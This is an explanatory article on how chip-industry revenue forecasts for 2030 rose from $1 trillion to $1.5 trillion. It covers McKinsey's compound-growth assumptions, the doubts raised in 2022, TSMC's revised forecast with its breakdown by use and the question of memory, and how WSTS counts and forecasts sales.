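# How the chip industry's 2030 revenue forecast went from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion

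## What the $1 trillion target counted and what it assumed

In May 2026 Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, raised its forecast for worldwide chip sales in 2030 from $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion (Reuters, *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030*, 2026). Within weeks WSTS, which pools chip companies' sales figures, forecast $1.51 trillion for 2026 alone (WSTS, 2026). By December it had raised its 2026 forecast to $1.8 trillion (EconoTimes, *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion*, 2026).

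The $1 trillion figure had circulated since early 2022. Consultancies, trade bodies and equipment makers all used it, and most reached it with the same short calculation.

### What the figure counts

Semiconductor revenue is what chip companies receive for the chips they sell in a year, in dollars not adjusted for inflation. WSTS (2017) sets out the rules that members of World Semiconductor Trade Statistics follow when they report sales. A product counts once it has passed its tests, whether the maker ships it in a finished package or as a bare piece of silicon. The total includes diodes, LEDs and pressure sensors as well as processors and memory, but not the phones, cars and servers that the chips go into.

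Forecasters do not add foundry revenue to this total. A foundry, such as TSMC, makes chips that other companies have designed. If a foundry charges a design company $1,000 to make a processor, and the design company sells it for $10,000, the market grows by $10,000. That price already covers the foundry's fee, so adding the fee would count the same $1,000 twice. The market research firm IC Insights used to list foundries alongside their customers in its ranking of suppliers, and accepted that this counted some sales twice, according to Elliott (2014), in *Foundries, fabless companies climb world semiconductor rankings*. IC Insights' *Top 10 Companies Hold 57% of Global Semi Marketshare* (2022) left pure foundries out of its market share calculations.

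Adding foundry revenue to total chip sales would have inflated the 2023 market by nearly a quarter. Foundries took in $124.0 billion that year, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report October 2024* (2024). Total chip sales were $527 billion, according to the World Semiconductor Council (WSC, 2024), which brings together the industry's national associations.

Some chips are also undercounted. A company that designs a processor for its own products and pays a foundry to make it never sells that processor as a chip. McKinsey's *Hiding in plain sight* argues that the usual estimates partly or completely overlook the value of such chips, and so understate the industry. WSTS's count of chip sales also includes estimates for companies that are not members, according to its *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation*.

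As a result, researchers get different totals for the same year. For 2021, Gartner had $583.5 billion, Omdia $587 billion and IC Insights $614.6 billion, a spread of about 5 percent in the starting point for a forecast.

Statisticians split chip revenue by product and, separately, by use. The two largest product categories are logic and memory. Logic chips compute. WSTS counts AI accelerators, the processors built to train or run AI models, as logic, but puts microprocessors and microcontrollers in a separate category. Memory chips store data and are mainly DRAM, fast working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, and flash, which keeps them. WSC (2025) reports that logic brought in $215.8 billion of the $631 billion total in 2024, and memory $165.5 billion. Analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound or voltage, came third with $79.6 billion.

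The line between logic and memory is somewhat imprecise. When one package combines parts from several categories, as an AI accelerator with memory stacked next to the processor does, under WSTS rules the seller should divide the billings among those categories where possible and otherwise report the whole package under its main function.

The split by use groups chips by the kind of equipment they end up in. According to Omdia figures reproduced in PwC's *State of the Semiconductor Industry*, computing (PCs, servers and the like) made up 36 percent of sales in 2021, communications, which includes phones, 34 percent, and cars 9 percent. Industrial and consumer equipment made up the rest. A DRAM chip may go into any of these, so the categories in the two splits overlap.

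Revenue is the number of chips sold times their average selling price, and the two can move separately. Memory sales rose 79 percent, from $92.3 billion in 2023 to $165.5 billion in 2024, while analog sales slipped. Part of the rise in memory sales came from higher prices. According to PwC, flash memory makers cut production during the 2023 glut until prices steadied, and DRAM prices climbed in 2024 as supply tightened. A newer memory chip that holds four times as much may cost more per chip but less per gigabit, so WSTS also measures the quantity of DRAM shipped in one-gigabit equivalents.

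### McKinsey's arithmetic

McKinsey's April 2022 article *The semiconductor decade* is a good example of the forecast because it states its inputs. McKinsey started from sales of about $600 billion in 2021 and assumed they would grow by an average of 6 to 8 percent a year until 2030.

Growth of this kind compounds: each year's percentage applies to the previous year's larger total. At 7 percent, $600 billion becomes $642 billion after one year and $687 billion after two, so the second step is bigger than the first. After n years the result is

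starting sales × (1 + yearly growth)ⁿ

Over the nine years from 2021 to 2030, $600 billion grows to $1.01 trillion at 6 percent a year (600 × 1.06⁹) and to $1.20 trillion at 8 percent (600 × 1.08⁹). The two extra percentage points add about $185 billion to revenue in 2030. McKinsey's *What's driving the semiconductor market*, the chart that goes with the article, shows $590 billion growing to $1,065 billion at a compound annual growth rate of around 7 percent. This is the constant yearly rate that would take the starting figure to the final one.

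McKinsey also assumed that prices would rise by about 2 percent a year, or about 20 percent over nine years. Without that increase, the quantity of chips in McKinsey's chart still grows by roughly half, but at 2021 prices revenue would have reached about $890 billion, short of the $1 trillion target.

McKinsey based the growth rate on "a range of macroeconomic assumptions" and a return to balanced supply and demand after the pandemic shortages, then checked it against share prices. If operating margins stayed at 25 to 30 percent, revenue at 48 listed chip companies would have to grow 6 to 10 percent a year to justify their share prices. This check is weaker than it looks, because investors in early 2022 were reading the same market news as the consultants.

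McKinsey expected about 70 percent of the growth to come from three uses: cars, computing and data storage, and wireless devices. Demand from cars would grow fastest, roughly tripling and raising their share of the market from 8 percent to between 13 and 15 percent. An electric car that largely drives itself might contain $4,000 worth of chips, compared with $500 in a basic petrol car. Computing and data storage was among the three mainly because it was already big. McKinsey expected it to grow only 4 to 6 percent a year, slower than the market as a whole.

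AI was part of that slow segment. The article mentions AI twice, once in a list of broad trends with remote working and electric vehicles, and once with cloud computing as a reason to buy servers.

This was a fair reading of the market at the time. Omdia later put 2022 sales of AI chips for data centres at just under $10 billion, according to ICT Business' *AI to Drive Semiconductor Revenues Past $1 Trillion in 2026*. That was less than 2 percent of all chip sales that year. Doubling or tripling that figure would hardly have changed the 2030 total.

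### The doubts of 2022

Not everyone in the industry believed the number, and nearly all the doubters thought it too high.

The best-argued objection came from Michael Yang, who led semiconductor research at Omdia, in a talk at an engineering conference in the spring of 2022. In *Will the Semiconductor Industry Reach $1T by 2030?*, McLellan (2022) contrasted McKinsey's article with Yang's talk, labeling the talk "it's a stretch". McLellan's label is slightly unfair to Yang, who considered $1 trillion reachable and rejected only the $1.2 trillion that some analysts were forecasting. But Yang did see the industry's cycle of booms and crashes as a serious obstacle.

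Yang argued that the record sales of 2021 owed much to shortages and high prices, especially in memory. Chipmakers had responded by announcing more than 80 new fabs (chip factories), and governments in several regions were paying for more because each wanted its own supply. Meanwhile, the pandemic's demand for home computers was fading. Design News, which covered the same talk, adds that buyers had been double-booking orders, as they had in earlier shortages, so part of the apparent demand was not real. Yang concluded that supply had already overtaken demand, that this would take time to work through the supply chain, and that sales would dip within 12 to 36 months. According to McLellan, such a dip would probably keep 2030 sales from reaching $1 trillion.

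A compound growth rate depends only on sales in the first and last years, but if sales fall early on, they have to grow faster in the remaining years to reach the same target. In Omdia's own series, as given in PwC's tables, sales were $595 billion in 2021, and the industry needed to grow 5.9 percent a year to reach $1 trillion in 2030. The dip came when Yang had predicted, and sales fell to $544 billion in 2023, which raised the required growth to 9.1 percent a year for the remaining seven years.

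Bob Johnson of Gartner was more sceptical than Yang about the date. SEMI (2022) reports that at a conference the trade association held in April 2022, Johnson forecast sales of $790 billion in 2026 and growth of just under 6 percent a year, which would bring sales to $1 trillion in 10 to 12 years, between 2032 and 2034. He said that higher volume alone would not be enough and that average selling prices would also have to rise. Sales passed his 2026 figure a year early, reaching $795.6 billion in 2025.

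The worry about cycles already had an answer. Park's *$580 Billion Global Semiconductor Sales Expected to Surpass $1 Trillion by 2030* relays the argument, from a January 2022 Wall Street Journal report, that chips now went into so many different products that a slump in one would no longer sink the whole market. In the same report, Tom Caulfield, head of the foundry GlobalFoundries, expected sales to double from $500 billion to $1 trillion in 8 to 10 years, after the industry had taken 50 years to reach the first $500 billion. The 2023 downturn weakened the argument that variety protects the market, as WSC's figures show a fall of 8.0 percent despite the new uses.

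### From forecast to target

By the spring of 2022 the figure was already a goal as well as a prediction. SEMI, whose members supply chipmakers with equipment and materials, built its April conference around it, and 3D InCites (2022), a trade site, described $1 trillion by 2030 as the meeting's "aggressive call to action". A month later SEMI's *ISS 2022* (2022) discussed what the industry would need to get there and what might stop it, such as inflation, supply-chain trouble and a shortage of skilled workers. SEMI later forecast 94 new fabs between 2022 and 2026 and said that reaching $1 trillion would take at least 50 more.

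A number used in this way is partly an argument for investment, and several of the organisations that repeated it had something to sell. ASML (2024), the Dutch company whose lithography machines print the finest patterns on chips, told its investors in November 2024 to expect chip sales of over $1 trillion by 2030, or about 9 percent growth a year from 2025. The same statement forecast how much customers would spend on its machines. This commercial interest doesn't make the figure wrong, and if anything, the interested parties turned out to be too cautious. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* compared the early forecasts and found SEMI's the highest, at $1.3 trillion.

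Consultancies and research firms reached nearly the same 2030 figure from different starting points and growth rates. Yole Group's *$1 Trillion by 2030* started from $672 billion in 2024 and added 6.8 percent a year. PwC's *State of the Semiconductor Industry*, with Omdia's data, started from $642 billion and added 7.7 percent. In September 2025 (the date comes from ANI's *Semiconductor market to grow from USD 627 billion in 2024*), PwC's *Semiconductor and beyond* started from $627 billion and added 8.6 percent. These rates give 2030 totals of about $1.00 trillion, $1.00 trillion and $1.03 trillion. The forecasts with lower bases used higher growth rates, as one would expect if forecasters were aiming for a familiar round number, though this doesn't prove that they were. Both PwC reports also draw on Omdia, so the forecasts were not fully independent and their agreement was weaker evidence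 than the number of reports would suggest.

The mix of uses within the total did change over these years. The table adds a January 2023 forecast by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher. The rates cover 2021 to 2030 in the first two rows and 2024 to 2030 in the others.

| Forecast | Sales in 2030 | Whole market, a year | Cars, a year | Computing, a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, April 2022 | $1,065bn | about 7% | about 13% (a tripling) | 4–6% |
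| DIGITIMES, January 2023 | $1,037bn (sum of five uses) | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| PwC with Omdia data, 2024 | $1,002bn | 7.7% | 10% | 9% |
| PwC, September 2025 | $1,030bn | 8.6% | 10.7% | 11.6% (servers and networks only) |

Computing climbs from well behind cars to less than one percentage point ahead of them, which PwC attributes to generative AI in its 2025 report. Yet the total barely changes. Forecasters had included AI but still expected the overall market to grow at its usual pace.

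Sales exceeded the 2025 forecast almost immediately. At PwC's average growth rate, they would have been about $681 billion in 2025 and $803 billion in 2027. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796 billion* (2026) reports actual 2025 sales of $796 billion, almost the level projected for 2027.

### January 2026: four years early

TechInsights, a research firm that had taken over IC Insights' annual market report, was one of the forecasters that had to revise their dates. In July 2024 it still expected the industry to reach $1 trillion in 2030, with growth peaking in 2025 and a possible decline in 2027, according to SemiMedia's *TechInsights* (2024). TechInsights' *The Semiconductor Industry's Trillion-Dollar Milestone* (2026), dated January 13, 2026, moved the date up to 2026. The firm expected growth of 26 percent that year after 23 percent in 2025, which would make three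 straight years above 20 percent for the first time since the PC boom of 1993 to 1995.

Forecasters did not yet agree. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider*, reports from SEMI's January conference that the association's head, Ajit Manocha, had been the first to name 2026 as the year sales would reach $1 trillion. TechInsights and the research firm IDC agreed, while IBS and Yole thought sales would fall far short. By February the US Semiconductor Industry Association also expected $1 trillion in 2026. Gulf Times' *Nvidia-led boom to turn chips into trillion-dollar industry* reports its chief executive, John Neuffer, as saying that the trillion was coming much faster than originally anticipated. Omdia, where the 2022 objection came from, also changed its forecast to more than $1 trillion in 2026.

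TechInsights says the old timeline assumed normal cycles, steady growth and predictable sources of demand, and that AI upset all three. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because some of these assumptions failed worse than others.

The assumption about demand caused most of the error. Sales of chips for computers grew by 64.4 percent in 2025, WSC (2026) reports, while the highest rate in the table above for any computing-related category is 11.6 percent. Sales to industrial customers grew by 5 percent, which is closer to the kind of growth the models assumed. Omdia's 2024 forecast had logic sales reaching $317 billion in 2030, but they had already reached $301.9 billion in 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025*. McKinsey's *Computing to propel chip boom*, a later forecast of $1.6 trillion, attributes 55 percent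 of the growth to computing and data storage.

Chip revenue also stopped tracking the wider economy. McKinsey had derived its growth rate from macroeconomic assumptions. Economic growth remained ordinary; TechInsights' *McClean Report January 2026* (2026) puts world output growth at 2.8 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025, and forecasts another 2.6 percent for 2026. Knowing these figures in advance would not have made a forecast of chip revenue more accurate.

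Yang was right about the timing of the downturn but still reached the wrong conclusion, because the recovery was much steeper than the 9.1 percent a year needed. Prices also moved far less evenly than the steady 2 percent increase McKinsey had assumed. TechInsights describes surging prices for AI processors and the stacked memory used with them, while prices for simpler parts such as sensors and diodes fell under Chinese competition.

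Even a better growth model would probably not have predicted $1 trillion by 2026 if it worked by extending past growth. The research firm Futurum calculated that chip sales grew by 4.0 percent a year from 2005 to 2015, by 7.3 percent from 2015 to 2025, and by 5.6 percent over the two decades together. From $631 billion in 2024, sales would reach $1 trillion in 2036 at the slowest of these rates and in 2031 at the fastest. Futurum rounded the long-run rate to 6 percent and got about 2032. Reaching $1 trillion by 2026 takes growth of 26 percent a year, far above the average for any ten-year stretch in that record.

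Readers can use the formula to work out what growth rate a target requires, how much of the result comes from prices, and how much a bad year would reduce it. Predicting the rate requires knowing who will buy the chips and with what money. The formula misleads just as easily in a boom. If the 26 percent growth that TechInsights expected for 2026 continued every year, sales would reach about $2.5 trillion in 2030.

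TechInsights made no such forecast in January. It projected total growth of 69 percent between 2024 and 2029, and its rates for 2025 and 2026 alone compound to 55 percent. That leaves about 9 percent for the following three years combined, or roughly 3 percent a year, which looks like a boom followed by a slump or at least a long pause. Some older executives at SEMI's conference also worried about a downturn, and wondered whether the next big dip would come late in 2026 or in 2027. Hutcheson, in the industry since 1978, reminded them of 1985, when chipmakers had built five times as many DRAM fabs as they needed and most of the fabs opened in the same year.

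## TSMC's forecast and its revision in 2026

Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president and deputy co-chief operating officer at TSMC, presents the company's view of the chip market at the technology symposia it holds each year for customers in North America, Taiwan, Europe, China and Japan. In 2025 he still used the familiar forecast of $1 trillion for 2030. A year later the forecast was more than $1.5 trillion. TSMC split both totals by use, so comparing them shows roughly where TSMC expects the extra revenue to come from.

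### The two forecasts

3D InCites' *TSMC 2025 Technology Symposium* (2025) reports the first version of the forecast, which TSMC presented in Santa Clara, California, in late April 2025. Chip sales would grow from $656 billion in 2024 to $1 trillion in 2030, and AI and high-performance computing (HPC) would make up over 45 percent of the 2030 total. In May, in TSMC's home city of Hsinchu, Zhang said smartphones would make up 25 percent, cars 15 percent and the Internet of Things (connected devices such as smartwatches and home appliances) 10 percent, according to Taiwan News (2025). Zhang also expected the market to grow by about 10 percent in 2025.

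Nenni (2026) published TSMC's new $1.5 trillion forecast on April 22, in *TSMC Technology Symposium 2026 Overview*, after Zhang had briefed the press ahead of the North American symposium in Santa Clara. Capacity's *TSMC's $1.5tn chip forecast signals decade of pressure* (2026) also places the revision at that symposium. The forecast is usually dated to May 14, three weeks later, when Reuters took it from the slides for that day's symposium in Hsinchu. Capacity says the change took roughly two years, but Zhang had repeated the $1 trillion forecast in May 2025, so TSMC revised it within twelve months.

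Focus Taiwan's *AI to drive semiconductor growth to US$1.5 trillion by 2030* (2026) gives the new shares in full. Each dollar amount below is a share multiplied by its total. The last row is the remainder after the named uses.

| Use | 2030 as forecast in 2025 | 2030 as forecast in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and HPC | 45% = $450bn | 55% = $825bn | +$375bn |
| Smartphones | 25% = $250bn | 20% = $300bn | +$50bn |
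| Cars | 15% = $150bn | 10% = $150bn | 0 |
| Internet of Things | 10% = $100bn | 10% = $150bn | +$50bn |
| Remainder | 5% = $50bn | 5% = $75bn | +$25bn |
| Total | $1,000bn | $1,500bn | +$500bn |

AI and HPC account for three quarters of the increase. The exact amounts are less certain than the pattern, because every share is a multiple of five and both totals are round numbers. If TSMC rounded each share to the nearest five points, the gain for AI and HPC could be anywhere from about $310 billion to $440 billion, and cars could have gained or lost several tens of billions. Still, $150 billion for cars is about what McKinsey's 2022 forecast implied (13 to 15 percent of $1,065 billion). Cars were expected to grow fastest, but their forecast revenue has stayed about the same while the total has risen by half.

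"AI and HPC" is also a wider category than it sounds. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists PCs, tablets, game consoles, servers and base stations under HPC. That segment made up 58 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, while AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage, according to SemiWiki's transcript of the company's January 2026 earnings call. If Zhang's market split uses the same categories as the annual report, which seems likely, a good part of the $825 billion is for chips in ordinary computers and in the servers around the accelerators.

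### Zhang's reasons

Zhang said that AI had developed far faster than expected and would replace smartphones as the industry's main source of growth. The argument is based on tokens, the small units of text, image or other data that AI models process and generate, because each one requires computation and therefore chips. Companies need chips both to train a model and to run it each time someone uses it, which the industry calls inference. Taipei Times reports that in the data Zhang showed in Hsinchu, training and inference each supplied half of the growth in 2026, and inference would be far ahead by 2030. Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (2026), on the European symposium, describes a feedback loop in which AI raises productivity, which leads companies to invest more in AI infrastructure and increases demand for advanced chips again.

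This is a reasonable argument for more computing but a less complete one for more revenue, because each dollar spent on chips buys more computing every year. Li Xiang, who runs business development for HPC at TSMC, said in August 2026 that the world's inference tokens had grown nearly 500-fold since 2022, according to *台積電：AI算力需求每年增五倍* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Even if 2026 chip sales reach the $1.8 trillion that WSTS forecast in December 2026, they will have only roughly tripled over those years. Li also expects a complete AI system in 2029 to have 50 times the computing power of one in 2024. The revenue from a given rise in tokens therefore depends on what buyers will pay for each chip.

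Nenni, who attended the briefing, attributes most of the growth expected for 2026 to higher prices, mainly for memory but also for Nvidia's AI chips, and a smaller part to the sale of more chips. TSMC's prices for wafers (the silicon discs it processes, which are later cut into chips) are stable, but the prices of finished chips are rising.

Nenni doesn't show a calculation, but TSMC's annual report gives some support. For 2026 the company expected server shipments to grow by a low-teens percentage, PC and smartphone shipments to fall, and car production to stay flat or dip slightly. It attributed the smartphone decline to scarce and expensive memory. For the market to grow by anything near the 45 percent Nenni reports with shipments like these, manufacturers have to put much more silicon into each device or pay much more for it. The report doesn't separate the effects of quantity and price.

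### How much growth is left after 2026

In Nenni's account of the briefing, TSMC had forecast 10 percent market growth for 2025, the market actually grew by 23 percent, and the projection from there was about 45 percent. Nenni takes the 45 percent as the growth rate for 2026.

WSTS counted $796 billion of sales in 2025, and 45 percent on top of that gives about $1.15 trillion in 2026. The yearly growth g that then leads to $1.5 trillion in 2030 solves

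1.15 × (1 + g)⁴ = 1.5

which gives a g of just under 7 percent. Starting from TSMC's own $656 billion for 2024 and adding 23 percent and then 45 percent gives $1.17 trillion for 2026 and a slightly lower rate, 6.4 percent.

The same calculation for the older forecast gives nearly the same growth rate after 2026. In May 2025, TSMC expected revenue to grow 10 percent that year, from $656 billion to about $722 billion. Reaching $1 trillion in 2030 then required growth of 6.7 percent a year, which implied about $770 billion for 2026. TSMC's implied figure for 2026 and its forecast for 2030 therefore both rose by 50 percent between the two forecasts, so the higher starting point explains almost all of the revision.

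Revenue is forecast to grow from $796 billion in 2025 to $1.5 trillion in 2030, with about half of the increase coming in 2026. The average growth rate of 13.5 percent a year therefore makes the AI boom look more sustained than it is in the forecast.

Two things could weaken the result. First, the 45 percent figure comes from a single report of a briefing. Taipei Times and Silicon Semiconductor report only that TSMC said sales would pass $1 trillion in 2026. If sales barely passed that mark, they would have to grow 10.7 percent a year to reach $1.5 trillion in 2030. Second, the 2030 forecast is for "more than" $1.5 trillion, which could mean $1.7 trillion. Reaching that from $1.15 trillion would take growth of about 10 percent a year.

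Even so, the forecast growth seems low given what Zhang said in Hsinchu, that the AI revolution was still at its beginning and that AI would carry the industry through the next decade and beyond. At just under 7 percent a year, it is slightly below the 7.3 percent that Futurum calculated for 2015 to 2025, when smartphones drove most of the growth. TSMC may expect prices to fall back after 2026, or it may have chosen a cautious round number because 2030 is hard to predict. After WSTS forecast $1.51 trillion for 2026 in June, TSMC's forecast of "more than" $1.5 trillion for 2030 implied almost no growth over four years, unless TSMC expected revenue well above that figure.

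### Whether the figure includes memory

In public accounts of its symposia, TSMC doesn't specify whether the $1.5 trillion includes memory chips. It may not, because TSMC makes logic chips and its annual reports measure the market without memory. If the forecast also excludes memory, the comparison with WSTS's totals, which include it, is wrong, and the forecast is far more ambitious than it looks.

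The starting figure of the 2025 forecast shows that it includes memory. TSMC's annual report for 2024 puts the market without memory at $514 billion that year, $142 billion less than Zhang's $656 billion. Only memory is big enough to explain that gap. The World Semiconductor Council puts 2024 memory sales at $165.5 billion, and the remaining mismatch of some $20 billion can be explained by differences between researchers' counts.

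The best evidence that the 2026 forecast includes memory is the statement that sales would pass $1 trillion in 2026. TSMC estimated the market without memory at $611 billion in 2025, so that market would have to grow by 64 percent in one year to reach $1 trillion. WSTS and Gartner both expected much slower growth. In June, WSTS forecast that non-memory sales would rise 25 percent in 2026, from $566 billion to $707 billion. Gartner (2026) forecasts a rise of about 22 percent, from $589 billion to $718 billion.

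The growth figures for 2025 also fit. TSMC's annual report says the market without memory grew by 19 percent, less than the 23 percent in Zhang's briefing, so the briefing must cover something that grew faster. Adding 23 percent to the 2024 total of $656 billion and subtracting the $611 billion for the market without memory leaves $196 billion for memory, 38 percent more than the $142 billion of the year before. WSTS counted a 39 percent rise in memory sales. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because changing the 23 percent by half a point changes the result by two or three points.

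TSMC almost certainly included memory in its forecast of 45 percent growth for 2026, because that rate is much too high for a market without it. WSTS's June forecast for the whole market, published six weeks after Zhang's briefing, was twice as high, at 90 percent. The difference lies almost entirely in how much memory revenue each forecaster expected. If non-memory sales reach WSTS's forecast of $707 billion, a total of $1.15 trillion leaves about $447 billion for memory. That is nearly twice the $230 billion of 2025 but far below the $804 billion WSTS expected.

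TSMC's annual reports also provide a basis for estimating how much memory its 2030 figures include. In the report for 2025, TSMC projects that the market without memory will grow about 10 percent a year through 2030. At that rate, it would grow from $611 billion in 2025 to about $984 billion in 2030, leaving about $516 billion for memory in a $1.5 trillion market. In the report for 2024, TSMC projected growth in the high single digits through 2029. Assuming 8 percent a year and extending that rate to 2030, the market without memory would grow from $514 billion in 2024 to about $816 billion, leaving only about $184 billion for memory in a $1 trillion market.

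On this reckoning, memory accounts for about $330 billion of the $500 billion that TSMC added. Reading "high single digits" as 7 to 9 percent, and allowing for rounding in the 10 percent, gives a range of $260 billion to $400 billion. This is consistent with the $375 billion for AI and HPC, because a memory chip in an AI server belongs to both groups. The estimate suggests that memory contributed at least as much to the revision as the processors that TSMC makes. The implied memory revenue of $516 billion in 2030 is more than a third below what WSTS expected for 2026, so TSMC's forecast implies that memory revenue will fall a long way from that level. If it doesn't, the 2030 total could end up well above $1.5 trillion.

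### A trillion dollars of TSMC-made chips

Zhang also said in Hsinchu that TSMC helped its customers earn more than $350 billion from chips in 2025, and that this would exceed $1 trillion in four years, Taipei Times reports. This claim doesn't fit the numbers above. The sum is what companies such as Nvidia receive for chips that TSMC makes for them, so it is several times larger than TSMC's own revenue.

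A year earlier, the equivalent figures were $250 billion in 2024 and $500 billion in 2030, according to 3D InCites. If "in four years" means 2030, TSMC has doubled its forecast for its customers' sales, and the $500 billion increase is as large as the whole revision of the market forecast. That leaves at most about $500 billion for all other chip companies in the new forecast, compared with $500 billion in the old one. Those companies include all the memory makers, whose sales WSTS already puts above $800 billion in 2026.

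The claim also conflicts with the annual report. The report's growth rate leads to a total non-memory market of $984 billion, but the claim puts TSMC-made chips alone at more than $1 trillion. To reach that by 2030, customers' sales would have to grow by about 23 percent a year from 2025, or by 30 percent a year if Zhang was counting four years from 2025. The report forecasts growth of 10 percent a year for the whole non-memory market.

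The $1.5 trillion forecast cannot exclude memory, because that reading does not fit the $1 trillion for 2026, as shown above. The $1 trillion for TSMC-made chips in 2030 therefore needs another explanation, although excluding memory would make it believable by itself, since TSMC-made chips would rise from 57 percent of the non-memory market in 2025 to 67 percent in 2030.

The difference may come partly from timing, since the annual report's projection was probably older than the speech, and partly from what the trillion counts. The designer of an AI accelerator buys the stacked memory from a memory maker and charges for it in the price of the finished product. If TSMC counts the full price, its trillion includes some revenue that WSTS would put under memory. TSMC hasn't explained how it arrives at the figure, and a supplier's statement about how much money it helps its customers make is close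 to advertising. Taken at face value, the figure suggests a total well above $1.5 trillion.

Zhang's forecast that the global foundry sector could reach $500 billion by 2030, reported by Focus Taiwan, is easier to reconcile with the annual report. The publication Capacity describes this sector as the contract manufacturing part of the industry, but TSMC's own definition is broader. Its "Foundry 2.0" adds packaging, testing, mask-making (masks are stencils for printing circuits) and all chipmakers with their own factories except memory makers. The sector was worth about $150 billion in 2023 under the old definition and about $250 billion under the new one.

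The broader sector reached $305 billion in 2025, so reaching $500 billion in 2030 would take growth of 10.4 percent a year, in line with the 10 percent for the non-memory market. The narrow definition would require much faster growth, so the forecast probably uses the broad one. But this forecast doesn't fit the $1 trillion forecast either. TSMC's revenue was $122 billion in 2025, roughly one dollar for every $2.90 of its customers' sales. At that ratio, $1 trillion in customer sales would bring TSMC about $350 billion, or 70 percent of a $500 billion sector, up from 40 percent in 2025.

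### What TSMC has published, and what it repeated

TSMC has released so little about its forecast that the details have to be pieced together. Press coverage gives the total for 2030, the shares by use, 2026 as the year revenue passes $1 trillion, and the general reasons. There is no public year-by-year path, split between memory and other chips, or assumption about prices. A page on the North American symposium by TSMC (2026) lists Zhang's talk under the title "Market Outlook" and says the full video will be available by invitation only. A write-up of the year's symposia by TSMC (2026) covers new manufacturing processes but has no market forecast. The company's annual reports do contain growth rates for the market, and they probably deserve more weight than a slide because they are formal documents for shareholders.

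TSMC gave customers and partners the same $1.5 trillion forecast for 2030, with the same shares, at a closed-door session in Shanghai in June, according to the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞's *AI丨台積電料全球半導體市場今年突破1萬億美元* (2026). Zhang repeated it in Yokohama on July 3, according to TechNews' *台積電：2030 年半導體市場將突破 1.5 兆美元* (2026) and DIGITIMES's *台積電張曉強：2030年半導體市場突破1.5兆美元 AI與伺服器佔比過半* (2026). A month earlier, WSTS had forecast the same amount for 2026. The later dates add little support to TSMC's figure, because repeating a slide on a tour of five regions doesn't show that the company checked it again.

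There is no sign of a newer 2030 market forecast. At the end of August, Li spoke about demand for computing but gave no market total. According to Li's figures, data centres used to add 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity a year, and TSMC expects them to add 30 to 40 gigawatts a year in the next few years. That is a one-time rise to about six times the earlier level, not the fivefold growth every year that the news site's headline describes. On October 15, TSMC raised the forecast for its own 2026 sales growth to 44 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), which mentions no change to the 2030 market figure.

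### What TSMC can see and what it wants

TSMC knows more about demand for AI chips than almost any outside forecaster, because it sees customers' plans that analysts have to guess at. Zhang says that nearly all AI accelerators now come from companies that design chips and leave the manufacturing to foundries. According to its annual report, TSMC plans its capacity with its customers and with their customers, which for AI chips are the cloud companies that buy them for data centres.

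Orders and plans are a much better guide to the next year or two than to 2030. They can also be misleading in a shortage, when buyers order more than they need, as they did in 2021. And TSMC doesn't sell memory, so it lacks comparable knowledge of the part of the market where its forecast and WSTS's differ most.

The company also gains when people believe in high demand, because it needs customers to fill its new factories and shareholders to accept the cost. TSMC planned nine new factory phases for 2026, against an average of four new factories a year from 2017 to 2024. HPC made up 68 percent of its sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026), which also reports that chief executive C.C. Wei saw no sign of a slowdown in AI demand. After the Shanghai session, people in the industry told the Chinese press that the forecast had strengthened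 their faith in AI and would help to dispel talk of a bubble.

However, if TSMC acts on an inflated forecast, it ends up with idle factories, whereas a consultancy that overestimates demand loses some reputation. TSMC's record so far doesn't suggest that it inflates its forecasts either. It expected the market to grow by 10 percent in 2025, but the market grew by 23 percent. In January 2026, Wei expected TSMC's own sales to rise by nearly 30 percent that year, Manufacturing Dive reports, and by October the company was forecasting 44 percent. TSMC also forecast in January that the whole Foundry 2.0 sector would grow by 14 percent, or about $43 billion, but TSMC alone is now on course to add about $54 billion.

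These misses all happened during a boom, when slow revisions leave forecasts too low. In a downturn they would leave TSMC's forecasts too high, and a forecast for 2030 has to allow for that possibility.

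## Counted sales and the forecasts of the industry's statistics body

WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026), published on June 2, forecast chip sales of $1.511 trillion for 2026. Nineteen days earlier, in Hsinchu, Zhang had given TSMC's forecast for 2030 as $1.5 trillion. TSMC's forecast dated from April, before the industry had published its first-quarter sales, which may explain part of the gap. But Zhang was still using it after those sales came out, and WSTS's experts also had no data from after March.

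WSTS publishes a count of past sales and a forecast based on that count. The count is reliable to within a few percent, but the forecast for 2026 nearly doubled in twelve months.

### How WSTS counts and forecasts

WSTS is a non-profit body that chip companies set up in 1986. Its 50 members report their sales every month in dollars and units, sorted by product and region, according to *WSTS 2026年春季半導体市場予測について* (2026), a notice from its Japanese council (WSTS日本協議会). WSTS counts a chip when its maker sells it to a third party, such as an electronics company, a contract assembler or a distributor. It assigns the sale to the region where it takes place, even if the buyer then builds the chip into a device abroad.

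The count therefore measures what chipmakers sell, which can differ from what their customers use. A chip still in a distributor's warehouse counts in full. If buyers stockpile chips during a shortage, as some did in 2021, recorded sales exceed use and may fall below it later.

WSTS says its members make up the "vast majority" of the industry, and it estimates the sales of the rest. Other researchers report somewhat higher totals. Omdia's *Global Semiconductor Revenue Surges 31% to Record $425bn in 2Q26* (2026) puts sales in the first half of 2026 at $752 billion, 7 percent above WSTS's $702 billion. For all of 2025, Gartner's total was $809 billion, less than 2 percent above WSTS's $796 billion.

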